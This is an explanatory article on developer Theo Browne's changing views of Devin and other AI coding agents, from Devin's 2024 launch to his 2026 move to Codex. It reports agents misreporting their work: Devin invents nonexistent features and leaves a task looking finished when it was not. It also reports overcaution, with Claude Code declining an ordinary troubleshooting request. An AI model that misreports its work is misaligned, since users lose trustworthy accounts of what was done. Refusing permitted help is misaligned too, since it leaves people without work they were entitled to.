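# Theo Browne on Devin and autonomous AI coding agents

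## Devin's launch in March 2024 and the doubts about its demonstrations

Theo Browne is a software developer who comments on programming tools on his YouTube channel, Theo - t3.gg. He worked for five years as an engineer at the livestreaming site Twitch, as he told Indie Hackers in *Theo Browne on how he's bringing in over $1M/yr as a creator*, and quit because Twitch would not let him build the tools he thought streamers needed. He built them at his own company, Ping, which helps livestreamers bring remote guests into a broadcast. AI Engineer's *Theo Browne*, a conference speaker profile, lists Ping in the Winter 2022 batch of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. In his blog post *I'm So Happy I Quit My Dream Job*, Browne wrote that complexity was killing the small companies he joined after Twitch and that he had pushed them towards simpler designs. He made the YouTube channel for experienced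 engineers because he found that most programming videos served beginners. He now also sells his own AI software.

Much of the argument Browne later joined concerns coding agents, programs in which a language model reads and edits code, runs commands and acts on the results in a loop. Code completion, an older kind of tool that GitHub Copilot made popular from 2021, suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects them. The programmer still has to run the program, read the error messages and work out what to try next. An agent does those steps too. Given a bug report, it searches the project, opens files, makes a change and runs the tests, and if they fail, it reads the failure and tries again. It can use test failures to correct its own mistakes, but it can also carry a wrong assumption through many steps while nobody is checking.

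### What Cognition claimed

On 12 March 2024 the startup Cognition announced a coding agent called Devin. The company had raised $21 million in a round led by the investment firm Founders Fund, and it marketed Devin as "the first AI software engineer", implying that the agent could take on whole engineering jobs by itself. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's Scott Wu (2024) wrote that Devin could plan and execute tasks "requiring thousands of decisions", using a command line, a code editor and a web browser inside an isolated computing environment. Short videos showed Devin building and publishing a website, setting up the training of a language model given only a link to research code, and fixing a logarithm bug in a Python algebra library.

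In a tweet the same day, Cognition (2024) made a claim that is not in Wu's post, that Devin had "successfully passed practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies". Outsiders could not check this because Cognition named neither the companies nor the questions. Cognition also wrote that Devin had completed "real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work, and set a record of 13.86% on a benchmark called SWE-bench. Outsiders could examine these two claims because Cognition supported the Upwork claim with a video and published its SWE-bench results.

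Browne is not known to have given an opinion of Devin in any video, stream or post in March or April 2024, so the doubts described below came from other people.

Gergely Orosz (2024) was an early doubter. In *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, he pointed out that the public had only video demonstrations and the accounts of people with access. He saw no sign of Devin's work on Cognition's own website, where he had naively expected to find some. He attributed the grand label to commercial pressure. More than 1.3 million developers were already paying for Copilot, at a price that a newcomer could hardly match. A startup offering one more assistant would get no attention, he argued, so it had to promise to replace the engineer. This is a guess about motive, and a company that exaggerates to get attention may still have a good product. The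 benchmark score is better evidence of whether Devin is one.

### How Cognition arrived at 13.86%

SWE-bench tests whether a system can fix real issues reported in open-source Python projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023, *SWE-bench*) started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review, from 12 popular projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, then discarded any where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The system receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the new tests. It gets credit for a task only if all the task's tests pass, including a median of 51 that check that existing behaviour still works. The average codebase has 438,000 lines and the average human fix changes 33, so a good part of the difficulty is finding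 where to make the change.

Cognition ran Devin on a random 25% of the tasks to save time, as it explained in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) three days after the launch. Devin solved 79 of the 570 issues, or 13.86%. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about three percentage points, so a lucky draw cannot explain the lead over the earlier scores of 1.96% and 4.80%.

Both earlier scores came from Claude 2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, but Jimenez and colleagues tested it differently for each. For the 1.96%, a text-search program picked out files that resembled the issue and gave them to the model, which then wrote a patch. At the prompt length where Claude 2 did best, the search found at least one of the files that needed editing in only about 35% of tasks, so for most of the benchmark the model was trying to repair code it had not been given. For the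 4.80%, the researchers supplied exactly the files that the human fix had changed, and Claude 2 solved 110 issues. In neither case could the model open another file, run the code or test its patch. Devin could do all of this for up to 45 minutes per issue, and 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes.

Cognition admitted in the report that neither figure was strictly comparable, and said it had charted the higher one for that reason. Wu had been less precise at the launch, when he wrote that all the other models were "assisted", meaning told which files to edit. The 1.96% figure that he quoted in the same passage as the 4.80% was in fact unassisted.

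Claude 2 was also getting old. A revised version of the SWE-bench paper lists Claude 3 Opus, a newer Anthropic model, at 3.79% with the same search program and no agent, nearly double Claude 2's score. The sevenfold jump from 1.96% to 13.86% therefore combines the effects of Devin's underlying model (which Cognition did not name), the freedom to look around the project, and the chance to test and retry. How much each contributed need not matter to buyers, who pay for the whole system, but it matters a good deal for Wu's claim that the company had made "advances in long-term reasoning and planning", because the score cannot separate such advances from the benefit of letting a model run its own code.

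Cognition was candid about individual cases in its report. In one success, Devin followed a mistaken suggestion in the issue exactly, ran the tests, got errors and corrected itself, which code completion alone could not have done. In one failure, Devin was asked to change how an algebra system compares rounded numbers, but it edited the wrong class and changed one comparison operator when four needed changing. In another, it had to add an option to every dataset loader in a project and missed two of them. Some failures were hardly Devin's fault. One task can be passed only by guessing the exact wording of an error message in the hidden test. Devin solved 23 of 100 sampled issues when Cognition let it see the tests in advance.

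Even if accurate, Devin's benchmark score of 13.86% covers only problems that someone else had already found and written up, in projects with good tests. Paid work often begins earlier, with a client who has to explain what they want. Readers confused the two almost at once. *Introducing Devin*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, presents the benchmark score as the share of real Upwork jobs that Devin could do, a figure Cognition never published.

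### The Upwork video

Cognition's evidence that Devin could do freelance work was a video of it handling one job. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a programmer not to be confused with Theo Browne, criticized the video in detail on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. Brown had more than 37 years of programming experience at Amazon, IBM, Sun Microsystems and various startups, according to freeCodeCamp's *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing*. He uses AI coding tools himself, but he objected to the way Devin was advertised.

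He began with what the client had asked for. The client wanted to run the computer vision models in a public code repository but had been unable to get the software versions to match. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* quotes the deliverable as "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS". An EC2 instance is a server rented from Amazon, so the job was to write a guide. Cognition left out the request for instructions, giving Devin only the post's first sentence, about running the models, and telling it to figure things out.

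Devin then set up the repository, wrote and debugged code, ran a model and compiled a report on the output, but it did not write the guide that the client wanted. Brown added that much of this coding was unnecessary, because the repository's README already explained how to run the models, and its steps still worked after a one-line change.

80 Level reported that the error Devin tracks down and fixes in the video was in a file Devin had created, not one from the client's repository. The video makes it look as though Devin is repairing someone else's code. Stephanie Palazzolo (2024), in The Information's *When Does 'Fake It Till You Make It' Just Become 'Faking It'?*, was slightly more cautious, calling the bugs "likely" Devin's own.

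Brown did the client's job himself in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it without completing it, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*.

The timing is the weakest part of the case. Brown and Devin were doing different jobs, and six hours of unattended computing might well cost less than half an hour of an engineer's attention, provided the result is right. It also seems unfair to blame Devin for misunderstanding the client, as 80 Level did, when Cognition had withheld half of the request. Debugging their own code is most of what programmers do, so an agent that can debug its own code has some value. These points don't justify the advertisement, however, because Cognition presented the video as Devin earning money on Upwork, and it shows no finished job and no payment.

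Cognition seems to have retreated from some of its claims. *The Pulse #90*, Orosz's issue of 18 April, carried the headline "Devin reversing ambitious claims", but the headline does not show which claims the company withdrew or in what words. Cognition's technical report predates the dispute by a month and covers only the benchmark.

Some people who had used Devin were impressed. Patrick Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe, wrote that "these aren't just cherrypicked demos" and that Devin was very impressive in practice. *Introducing Devin* treats his comment as the best reason to believe the company, but Wu's launch post thanks Collison by name among Cognition's supporters, so he was hardly neutral. The developer Mckay Wrigley published a half-hour session with Devin, which is better evidence than a two-minute clip, though he was an enthusiast for AI in general and chose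 what to publish. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the search company Perplexity, called Devin's demonstration the first of any agent that seemed to reach human level and work reliably. But a demonstration is weak evidence of reliability, which somebody would have to test by giving Devin a series of ordinary tasks and counting how many it completed.

### Answer.AI's month with Devin

The research company Answer.AI tested Devin some months later, after Cognition had begun selling it to the public for $500 a month, a price reported by Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, published on 8 January 2025, reports 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results from 20 tasks. The tasks involved creating new projects, doing research, analysing existing code and modifying existing projects.

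The trial had started well. The first task was to copy data from a database in Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation, talked the user through the necessary permissions and delivered a correct spreadsheet in about an hour, with only a few minutes of work from a person. A colleague then had Devin build a planet tracker, using only his phone to direct it. Only one of the next 18 tasks succeeded, bringing the total to three.

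In one failure, someone asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service, which Railway does not support. A competent engineer would have found this out and reported it. Devin spent more than a day trying various approaches and invented features that do not exist. Other failures took less of Devin's time and more of the team's. One team member spent several hours working through Devin's attempts at a feature to check user input against a database, then gave up and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. Devin's security review of fewer than 700 lines of code produced many false alarms. Devin also appeared to have finished a colour theme for a website, but somebody noticed that the site was still showing the default colours.

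Johno Whitaker, one of the testers, concluded that the tasks Devin could do were so small and well defined that he might as well do them himself, and he expected it to fail at larger ones. The team went back to tools that the developer steers at each step, such as Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model. Hamel Husain complained that Devin worked poorly with Answer.AI's internal tools even when given extensive documentation, a problem he had not had with Cursor.

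Twenty tasks is a very small test. Even if they had been a random sample of programming work, 3 successes in 20 would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 38%. But one team picked the tasks from its own work, some depended on its unusual in-house tools, and the people who wrote the instructions also judged the results. The team did not run every task through Cursor, so its preference for Cursor rests more on experience than on a measured comparison. Cognition has kept changing Devin since, and the numbers apply only to that winter's version.

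The low success rate troubled the team less than being unable to predict which tasks Devin would complete. Tasks similar to the early successes failed in unexpected ways, though with only three successes, any pattern would have been hard to spot. For someone deciding whether to hand over a task and leave it unsupervised, this unpredictability matters more than the average success rate. An agent that fails most of the time can be useful if its user knows which tasks to give it, or can see within minutes that a result is wrong. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* describes people who could do neither, and who spent more time trying to salvage the failures than they would have spent writing the code.

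## His prediction of a plateau and his case for human review, August 2024 to October 2025

Browne's own doubts in this period began with the language models that Devin and every other coding agent depend on. On 8 August 2024 he published the video *AI isn't gonna keep improving*, a claim he has since retracted. He argued that the gains from large language models were shrinking and that further progress would need new architectures. He compared this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which held for decades and then slowed. He also promoted the ARC Prize, a contest offering $1.1 million in prizes to encourage new ideas in AI.

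The history of chips is more encouraging than the video's title suggests. Clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, but computers kept getting faster because manufacturers put several processors on one chip and built specialised ones, including the graphics processors that now train language models. The comparison therefore supports the view that any single method eventually stops producing improvements. But somebody had another method ready, so it gives no reason to expect improvement to stop altogether.

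### What happened to the plateau

The ARC Prize uses a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, that the AI researcher François Chollet created in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge, so memorising facts should not help much. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

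Language models did very poorly at this. Developers made them more than 10,000 times bigger between 2020 and early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), while the best score by any system stayed around 34%. General-purpose models scored far lower, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

These figures fit Browne's argument that bigger models were not enough, but they are odd evidence that gains were shrinking. A model family that goes from 0% to 5% in four years has had no period of fast progress to slow down from. ARC tested an ability that the models lacked, and models can lack one ability while improving quickly at others, as Anthropic's had on SWE-bench.

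The contest did produce new methods. The team MindsAI reached 55.5% on ARC in 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The team used test-time training, in which a model gets a little extra training on each puzzle before answering it. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) explains that the training data comes from altering the puzzle's own examples to create more.

OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, were stronger evidence against a plateau. The company released the first, o1, in September 2024, five weeks after Browne's video. In December, a preview of o1's successor, o3, scored 75.7% on ARC, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computing power.

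Chollet's explanation of this result, in ARC Prize's announcement, partly supports Browne. Chollet wrote that nobody could have got these scores by giving GPT-4 more computing power, and that "further progress is about new ideas." He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, with another model judging which are promising. But o3 was still built on a large language model. Browne was wrong about what progress required if by "new architectures" he meant a replacement for language models. If he meant any new way of training or running them, he was right about that, but wrong to think that improvement was about to stall. Chollet mentions that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had hinted at research along these lines in June 2023, but Browne had to judge the field by its released products, which would not have shown it.

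Progress on ARC still counts against Browne's prediction of a plateau, though there are reasons to discount the o3 score. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of ARC's public training tasks, and the version it released in April 2025 was not the one tested. o3's better score also cost about $4,560 per task, by ARC Prize's later estimate, when a person could be hired for about $5. But the cost fell quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that by December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64 per task.

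ARC Prize released a harder version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, in early 2025. Ordinary people could still solve the tasks, but *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning contest entry that year scored only 24%. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54.2% in December. So reasoning models had not mastered every kind of new puzzle, but they were still improving.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models can reliably automate a task if their training data covers the necessary knowledge and something can check the answer. Programming often meets both conditions, because the internet is full of code and agents can run tests. ARC is deliberately designed so that knowledge doesn't help, so it was a poor guide to how soon agents would get good at programming. By the same reasoning, agents would probably keep making mistakes wherever no test measures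 what the programmer cares about.

### Vibe coding and the fear of being left behind

By early 2025 the debate had moved from whether models would improve to how far programmers should trust them. In February Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by prompting a model and forgetting that the code exists. Y Combinator, which had funded Browne's company, used the phrase in its video *Vibe Coding Is The Future*. The firm's chief executive, Garry Tan, called vibe coding the dominant way to code and warned programmers who weren't doing it that "you might just be left behind."

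Browne answered the video in a conversation of nearly three hours with ThePrimeagen, a programmer and streamer who was more sceptical of AI tools. This account of it comes from TwinMind's machine-made summary, *My Thoughts On "Vibe Coding" (And Prime)*. Browne rejected Tan's warning, arguing that being late is often an advantage. He had taken up React, a popular library for building web interfaces, five or six years after its release and had done well with it. People who start early may learn habits they later have to unlearn. The other example in the conversation was mobile development, where early adopters learned platforms that were soon abandoned, while later ones went straight to iOS and Android.

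This is a good reason not to panic, but one successful latecomer doesn't show that starting late has no disadvantages. Browne could already program when he came to React, and React had stayed recognisably the same tool in the meantime. His argument is strongest if AI tools become easier to use as they improve, so that people who wait have less to learn. It is weaker for people whose competitors are shipping products now, as is the case for most founders Y Combinator funds.

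Tan's main evidence was a survey in which a quarter of the founders in Y Combinator's current batch said that AI had generated more than 95% of their code. Jared Friedman, another partner, stressed that these were technical people who could have built their products by hand. He took the percentage to mean the share of characters produced by a model rather than typed by a human, excluding imported libraries.

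A founder who checks every line and one who never looks at the code could both report 95% on this measure. One founder quoted in the video said he doesn't write much code and just thinks and reviews, which is nearly the opposite of Karpathy's definition of vibe coding. The survey therefore shows that models were doing most of the typing at some very young companies, but not how many of those companies were vibe coding. The answers were also the founders' own estimates, as were the video's claims of tenfold and hundredfold speedups. Y Combinator invests in companies that sell AI tools, so it had a reason to like these answers.

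According to TwinMind, Browne worried that the engineers such companies eventually hired would inherit code that nobody understood, and that founders who couldn't judge code would struggle to recognise a good engineer. The Y Combinator partners partly agreed. They expected vibe coding to get a company to its first successful product, but thought it would then need a different sort of engineer to make the system cope with growth.

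Browne and the partners largely agreed about debugging. Browne thought models were bad at finding and fixing their own bugs, and that regenerating the code was often easier. The partners said their survey showed the tools to be "terrible at debugging". Friedman described having to spoon-feed instructions to the model or tell it to start from scratch, since it could rewrite a thousand lines in seconds. Regenerating code is sensible for a small, self-contained feature but riskier in an older system, because the discarded code may contain fixes for undocumented problems, and the new version may bring those problems back.

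But the weakness in debugging depended on the model, and the reasoning models that had contradicted Browne's prediction of a plateau were already reducing it. Browne found Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best at styling and other front-end work but poor at debugging, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, was slower but debugged better. The partners had seen the same difference among founders, who wrote code with Sonnet in an editor and then pasted their bugs into ChatGPT to use its reasoning models. One partner thought the complaint about debugging might be out of date within six months.

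### The banner that sent 6.6 million events

Browne makes his clearest case for human review in his video *AI code is here. We need to be responsible with it*, which starts from an expensive mistake by Devin. TwinMind's *AI code is here. We need to be responsible with it* recounts that the agent had added an analytics event to a website's banner. In one week the site sent 6.6 million events to PostHog, a service companies use to record what visitors do. The bill was $733, on top of a $500 subscription to Devin.

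The website's owner is unclear, and nothing suggests that it was Browne. The date of the mistake is also uncertain. Cognition began selling subscriptions at that price in December 2024 and introduced a $20 plan in April 2025, which TechTwitter's *The Devin AI Story* (2026) treats as the product's move to a mass market. The mistake probably happened between those dates, but it could have happened later because Cognition kept a $500 plan for teams.

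Programmers build modern web pages from components, such as menus, buttons and banners. A component "mounts" when the browser inserts it into the page, and a programmer can attach code that runs each time this happens. Devin put the event in that code, so the site reported to PostHog every time the banner appeared, whether or not the visitor clicked on it. If the banner was on every page, someone who read ten pages might send ten events. A page that kept removing and re-creating its banner would send many more.

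The total averages about eleven events a second around the clock. The known facts fit either a busy site sending one event per page view or a quieter site mounting the banner repeatedly. PostHog gives customers a million free events each month, then charges by use. If the site had its whole allowance left, it paid for 5.6 million events at roughly 13 cents per thousand. A developer testing the page alone would never notice the cost at that price.

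An agent that checks its work in the usual way will miss this sort of error. The code ran, the banner appeared, and the event reached PostHog, so a test that checked all three could have passed. Seeing the problem required knowing how often the line would run on the live site and what each run would cost, and neither is in the code. Devin might have caught it if somebody had told it about the traffic and the pricing. A human programmer could easily have made the same mistake, so the incident is little help in judging whether Devin was worse than a person. It does show that passing tests are not enough to justify publishing a change that nobody has read.

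Browne concluded that people have to review AI-generated code more carefully, at a time when they want to do it less. Code had become quick to write but took as long as ever to read. According to TwinMind, he complained about teams whose members, when asked about their own code, replied that Claude had generated it. He recommended that programmers clear the pull requests waiting for them before opening an editor, and set aside an hour at the end of the day for more reviews. They should also go through their own changes piece by piece before committing them, and open a pull request even when working alone, so that they read the code once more as a reviewer. He thought automated reviewers such as CodeRabbit were helpful but could not replace someone who knows the system well enough to guess what might go wrong.

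Besides human review, Browne wanted services like PostHog to warn customers aggressively before a large bill and to refund honest mistakes, as PostHog had offered to do here. He also wanted teams to be quicker to roll back bad changes. These measures seem at least as important as reading the code twice. A tired reviewer can approve a harmless-looking line about a banner, but an alert on the first day would have caught the problem regardless of who wrote the line. Browne was wary of hard spending limits because they can take a service down. That is a serious objection for a database, but a site still works if it stops recording banner views.

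His advice takes more time to follow as agents improve. If an agent writes five times as much code and a person must read all of it carefully, reading soon takes up most of the day. Answer.AI had already run into a version of this problem with Devin. Browne still held to at least the core of his advice in May 2026, when he replied to ThePrimeagen's later criticisms and opposed merging agents' work without a human check, according to YouTube Summaries' *Prime is right about AI* (2026).

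### The tools he used in 2025

Browne's first verdicts on Claude Code, Codex and the later versions of Devin are harder to establish than his preference for the code editor Cursor. In the conversation with ThePrimeagen, he described Cursor as the choice of experienced developers and its rival Windsurf as mostly for beginners. Friedman had given a technical reason to prefer Windsurf, which indexed the whole codebase and found the relevant files itself, while Cursor's users largely had to say where to look. An experienced programmer who knows the code loses little by pointing to the right file, so both men may have been right about their own users. Browne used Cursor for a long time, and YouTube Summaries' *New AI coding workflow* (2026), from May of that year, lists it as part of the setup he had just abandoned.

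Claude Code appeared in February 2025 and Codex that spring, but users couldn't yet leave either one alone with a large job. In an interview published by the programmer Simon Willison, Cat Wu of Anthropic's Claude Code team later recalled that users had to watch the early version of Claude Code at every step (Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). Y Combinator's founders barely mentioned Devin in the survey, and the partners said that those who used it kept it to small features because it didn't understand the codebase well enough for serious ones.

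By the autumn, agents were nonetheless producing a great deal of code that people accepted. A chart that Willison posted tracks the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged from late May to 1 October 2025. Devin's rate was around 65%, Cursor's between 75% and 85%, and GitHub Copilot's above 90%, while Codex's fell from about 80% to 60%. Devin's rate is not comparable with its far worse record at Answer.AI, since users choose which tasks to give an agent and may correct its work before merging. The ranking is also doubtful, because some agents open a pull request as soon as they start and others only after the user has looked at the result.

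## Claude Code, Codex and his change of mind, November 2025 to December 2026

Browne dates the change in his thinking to November and December 2025, when he began using Claude Opus 4.5, a new model from Anthropic. He explained the change in *Everything we knew about software has changed* (2026), a keynote he gave on 2 July 2026, the final day of the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco (AI Engineer, 2026; *WF26*, 2026). He told the audience he was "kind of going through some AI psychosis", a joke about how disorienting the previous eight months had been.

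### From tool calls to delegation

Browne described three stages of progress and tied each to a Claude model. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made tool calls reliable. A tool call is a short structured message that a model outputs to trigger an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the action and returns the result. Browne acknowledged that earlier models could make tool calls too, but he thought Sonnet was the first to make them consistently enough for daily work in a real codebase.

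Small gains in reliability matter a lot because an agent makes many calls to finish a job. If a job takes 30 calls and a single bad one ruins it, an agent that gets each call right 95% of the time will succeed on about 21% of jobs. At 99% per call, it will succeed on about 74%. Real agents recover from many bad calls, so the true effect is smaller, but it helps explain why a modest improvement in a model could feel like a new kind of tool.

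Opus 4.5 brought the second stage, in which an agent could work for hours without losing track of the job. Browne had been used to asking for one step, waiting, and then asking for the next. Now he could state what he wanted and the model "could figure it out a lot of the time". It also tested its work and got it into a good state. Devin had already run for long periods, including more than a day on Answer.AI's impossible Railway deployment, but long runs now tended to produce something that worked.

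The third stage is delegation, which Browne associated with Anthropic's Mythos. He said it was the first model that seemed to understand both itself and the codebase, meaning it could divide a job into parts, start other models to do them, and have the results verified. He argued that users only have to ask for this and need no custom software.

Users may not have to build anything, but the harness still has to give the model a way to start sub-agents. *The good parts of Claude Code, made to be stolen*, a machine-made summary of another of Browne's videos, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this. Fable, the publicly available version of Anthropic's Mythos, wrote about 240 lines of throwaway JavaScript that ran sub-agents in stages called audit, rule and verify, and composed their prompts as it went. Ordinary code controlled the order of the work, and the models were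 used for the parts that needed judgment. Browne considered this Claude Code's best feature, but it cost roughly $100 in ten minutes. At that rate, delegation might be worthwhile for auditing a whole codebase, but probably not for a small task such as fixing a button.

This three-stage history is one user's impression, unsupported by measurements. It also attributes to the models some progress that may have come from the harnesses. Claude Code did not exist when Sonnet 3.5 came out, and Anthropic had been improving it for most of a year by the time Opus 4.5 was released. Cognition's first benchmark score for Devin likewise did not separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

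Browne now credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the first leap, but Anthropic released the first version of that model in June 2024, seven weeks before he published his video predicting a plateau. He may have been thinking of the revised version that came out that October, or he may have needed a few months with the model in a good editor to see what it could do.

### What he retracted

In the talk, Browne withdrew his 2024 claim that the gains from language models were shrinking, saying, "I was wrong when I claimed that we were hitting a wall before." He was now confident that the models would keep getting better, and thought they were improving faster than programmers.

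Browne did not mention Devin, and his retraction does not imply that Cognition's launch claims were fair, since Devin could have been oversold in March 2024 even if models improved much faster than expected. He also did not withdraw his argument that people should review code written by AI.

His new confidence rests on much the same reasoning as his old pessimism. Both times he expected the current pace of progress to continue, having seen it slowing in 2024 and moving quickly in 2026. The second forecast has been more accurate so far, but a series of good models doesn't guarantee that the next one will be good.

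Browne also said that most of the tickets he had closed at his previous job "could be trivially solved" with Opus 4.5, so that work would gain nothing from Mythos. If he is right, better models had already stopped making a difference to a good deal of ordinary programming, and programmers would have to attempt bigger things to benefit. Johno Whitaker of Answer.AI had complained that the tasks Devin could handle were too small to be worth delegating, whereas Browne complained that programmers were still choosing small tasks when they no longer had to. Browne was judging his old tickets from memory, though, and a ticket looks easier to someone who already knows the fix.

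He illustrated the change with three of his own projects, comparing how he saw them now with how he would have seen them a year earlier. He would have called a program that collected popular programming jokes from Reddit a side project. It had taken two or three days to build in 2021, but now he considered it a page of instructions for an agent. He would have called Ping, his company, a startup, but now considered it a side project. Lakebed, a cloud hosting service with built-in user login and databases, would have been "too big". He was still working on it and now considered it a startup.

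These categories measure the effort of writing software, which is only part of running a company. Browne claimed that a team could build a database platform into its product in a day or two, enough for most users to start trying it, though he conceded that he was not promising anything as reliable as RDS, Amazon's managed database service. That could help a startup looking for its first customers. But a business choosing where to store its records cares about backups, security and support when the database fails, and a quick first version does not resolve those concerns.

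### The text file that plans his morning

Browne had already replaced one working service with a text file, so the joke collector's new category was not entirely hypothetical. The old service sorted his open pull requests, had AI review them and helped him decide which to deal with first. He replaced it with a Markdown file (plain text with light formatting) with instructions for an agent to look at all the open pull requests in four GitHub repositories, work out the status of each piece of work and help him prioritise. The agent then updates a web page, uploads it to Amazon's storage service and gives him the address. A scheduler starts the job at nine each morning, and Browne said the page was ready between 9:15 and 9:20.

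The scheduler gives the file to an agent such as Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, which carries out the instructions and decides whatever they leave open. The agent chooses the commands that fetch the pull requests and how much of each discussion to read. It also judges whether each change is ready, stalled or waiting for somebody, and decides what order to list them in. With older automation, a programmer would have had to write rules for much of this in advance.

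Browne chose the repositories, the schedule and the form of the report, and he decides what to do after reading it. The instructions he described do not include merging, rejecting or editing anything. A poor report might therefore waste part of his morning, but it cannot break his software, and he can check any entry by opening the pull request.

Even so, the agent has some influence over his decisions. If it wrongly puts an urgent security fix at the bottom of the page, he may not get to it that day, and the page will look as tidy as a correct one. An agent may also rank the same list differently on two mornings, which a fixed rule would not do. These errors and inconsistencies are tolerable in a personal to-do list, because its only reader is the person best placed to notice something odd. They would be much less tolerable if the agent also merged whatever it ranked first.

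Browne joked that many companies at the conference had products that could be Markdown files too. Some probably do sell little more than a good prompt. But his file works partly because he is its only user, and a company's customers would expect someone other than themselves to notice when the report is wrong.

He did think agents had made it easier to reject code. Programmers often merge a colleague's imperfect work because the colleague spent a week or two on it and rejecting it would mean an unpleasant conversation. They don't have to feel bad about throwing away an agent's work, so if people still review code, their reviews should be more honest.

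### Why he left Claude Code

Browne had stopped using Claude Code as his main agent three months before his talk, although all three models in the talk were Anthropic's. Most of his complaints were about Anthropic's behaviour as a company. Theo's Takes (2026), an unofficial site that summarises his videos, covers the dispute in entries from the first week of April.

One complaint was about usage limits. Anthropic's $200-a-month plan had been giving heavy users up to $5,000 worth of computing, and the company cut their limits during the busiest hours of the working week. Browne accepted that Anthropic was short of computing power and had to do something, but he objected that it had made the change before telling anyone and that the explanation came in an employee's personal tweet.

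He was angrier about OpenClaw, a personal assistant program that some people ran on Claude subscriptions. Anthropic blocked it, then blocked a workaround by checking for the name "OpenClaw" in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with a user's request. In his video of 6 April, *Claude Code is unusable now*, Browne put the name into a system prompt, asked a trivial question and got an error. It is strange for a customer's request to fail because of a word in the text, though a company can reasonably refuse to let an always-running program use a plan priced for people. Anthropic had also sent GitHub a mass copyright notice that took down his copy of a public Claude Code repository, in which he had changed a single word. It later withdrew the notice for most of the affected repositories.

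None of this concerns Claude Code's ability to program. The closest the April videos came to testing ability was when Dropbox, the file-syncing app, froze on Browne's computer. According to Theo's Takes, Claude Code declined to help because the problem fell outside software engineering. Codex stopped the frozen process, searched the web for similar cases and found that a duplicate installation had caused the problem. It then deleted the duplicate and gave him a checklist for reinstalling the app.

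That troubleshooting is impressive, but it is one task, and Claude Code refused it rather than trying and failing. Browne suspected that Anthropic had changed the instructions it sends from its servers. If so, the comparison reflects what each company allowed its agent to do more than what the models could do. His move was not purely a protest, since he also cited better models among his reasons for recommending the alternatives.

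Afterwards, he changed the terminal shortcut that had started Claude Code to start Codex instead, with an option that lets Codex run commands without asking permission each time. This suggests he had come to trust agents in general, since an agent that can delete an installation without asking could delete the wrong one.

He still admired parts of Claude Code. In *The good parts of Claude Code, made to be stolen*, he listed features that he missed in other harnesses and hoped their makers would copy. They included side conversations that don't interrupt the main job, rewinding a session to try a different approach, and controlling a desktop session from a phone. Claude Code can also run a script when it loads a set of saved instructions, which gives the model the information it needs without a separate step to fetch it.

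### A hundred threads in five days

By late May, Browne was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for almost everything and Claude only for quick landing pages. According to YouTube Summaries, he described how he worked in his 27 May video, based on five days he had spent building Lakebed alone. He ran the Codex harness through T3 Code, his own app for managing agents from several companies.

His prompts were usually no longer than two sentences. He did not name the files to change, because he thought the model was better at finding them than he was. A year earlier, when he used Cursor, he mostly had to point the model to them himself. Short prompts work only if the agent can find the missing information elsewhere. Browne supplied it in a file called AGENTS.md, which he wrote by hand as a letter about how and why he builds things, with a glossary of his terms. When he wanted the agent to imitate another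 project, he downloaded its code and told the agent where to find it instead of describing the project.

He started a new thread, or conversation, for each task, so the agent had to explore the codebase again each time but did not carry over stale assumptions from earlier work. He used about 100 threads in the five days, nearly all with a single prompt. He worked directly on the main version of the code instead of giving agents separate copies to edit in parallel.

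The agents could also check their own work by running commands and tests, and Codex could operate the computer, clicking through an app as a user would. This extended testing and retrying to things that only show up on the screen. Browne reported that four or five of more than 50 threads failed on the first attempt.

Taken at face value, that is a failure rate of at most about 10%. Even if the threads were a random sample of his work, five failures in 50 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. It is unclear how he chose those 50, or how the rest of the hundred or so threads went. He picked the tasks, wrote the prompts and decided what counted as a failure. The project was also new, with no old code to break and few if any users to report problems.

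A count like this mostly catches failures that are immediately obvious. Devin's expensive analytics banner, for example, would have counted as a success on its first day. Comparing Browne's figure with Answer.AI's results with Devin also wouldn't show how much agents had improved, because the tasks, users and standards were all different.

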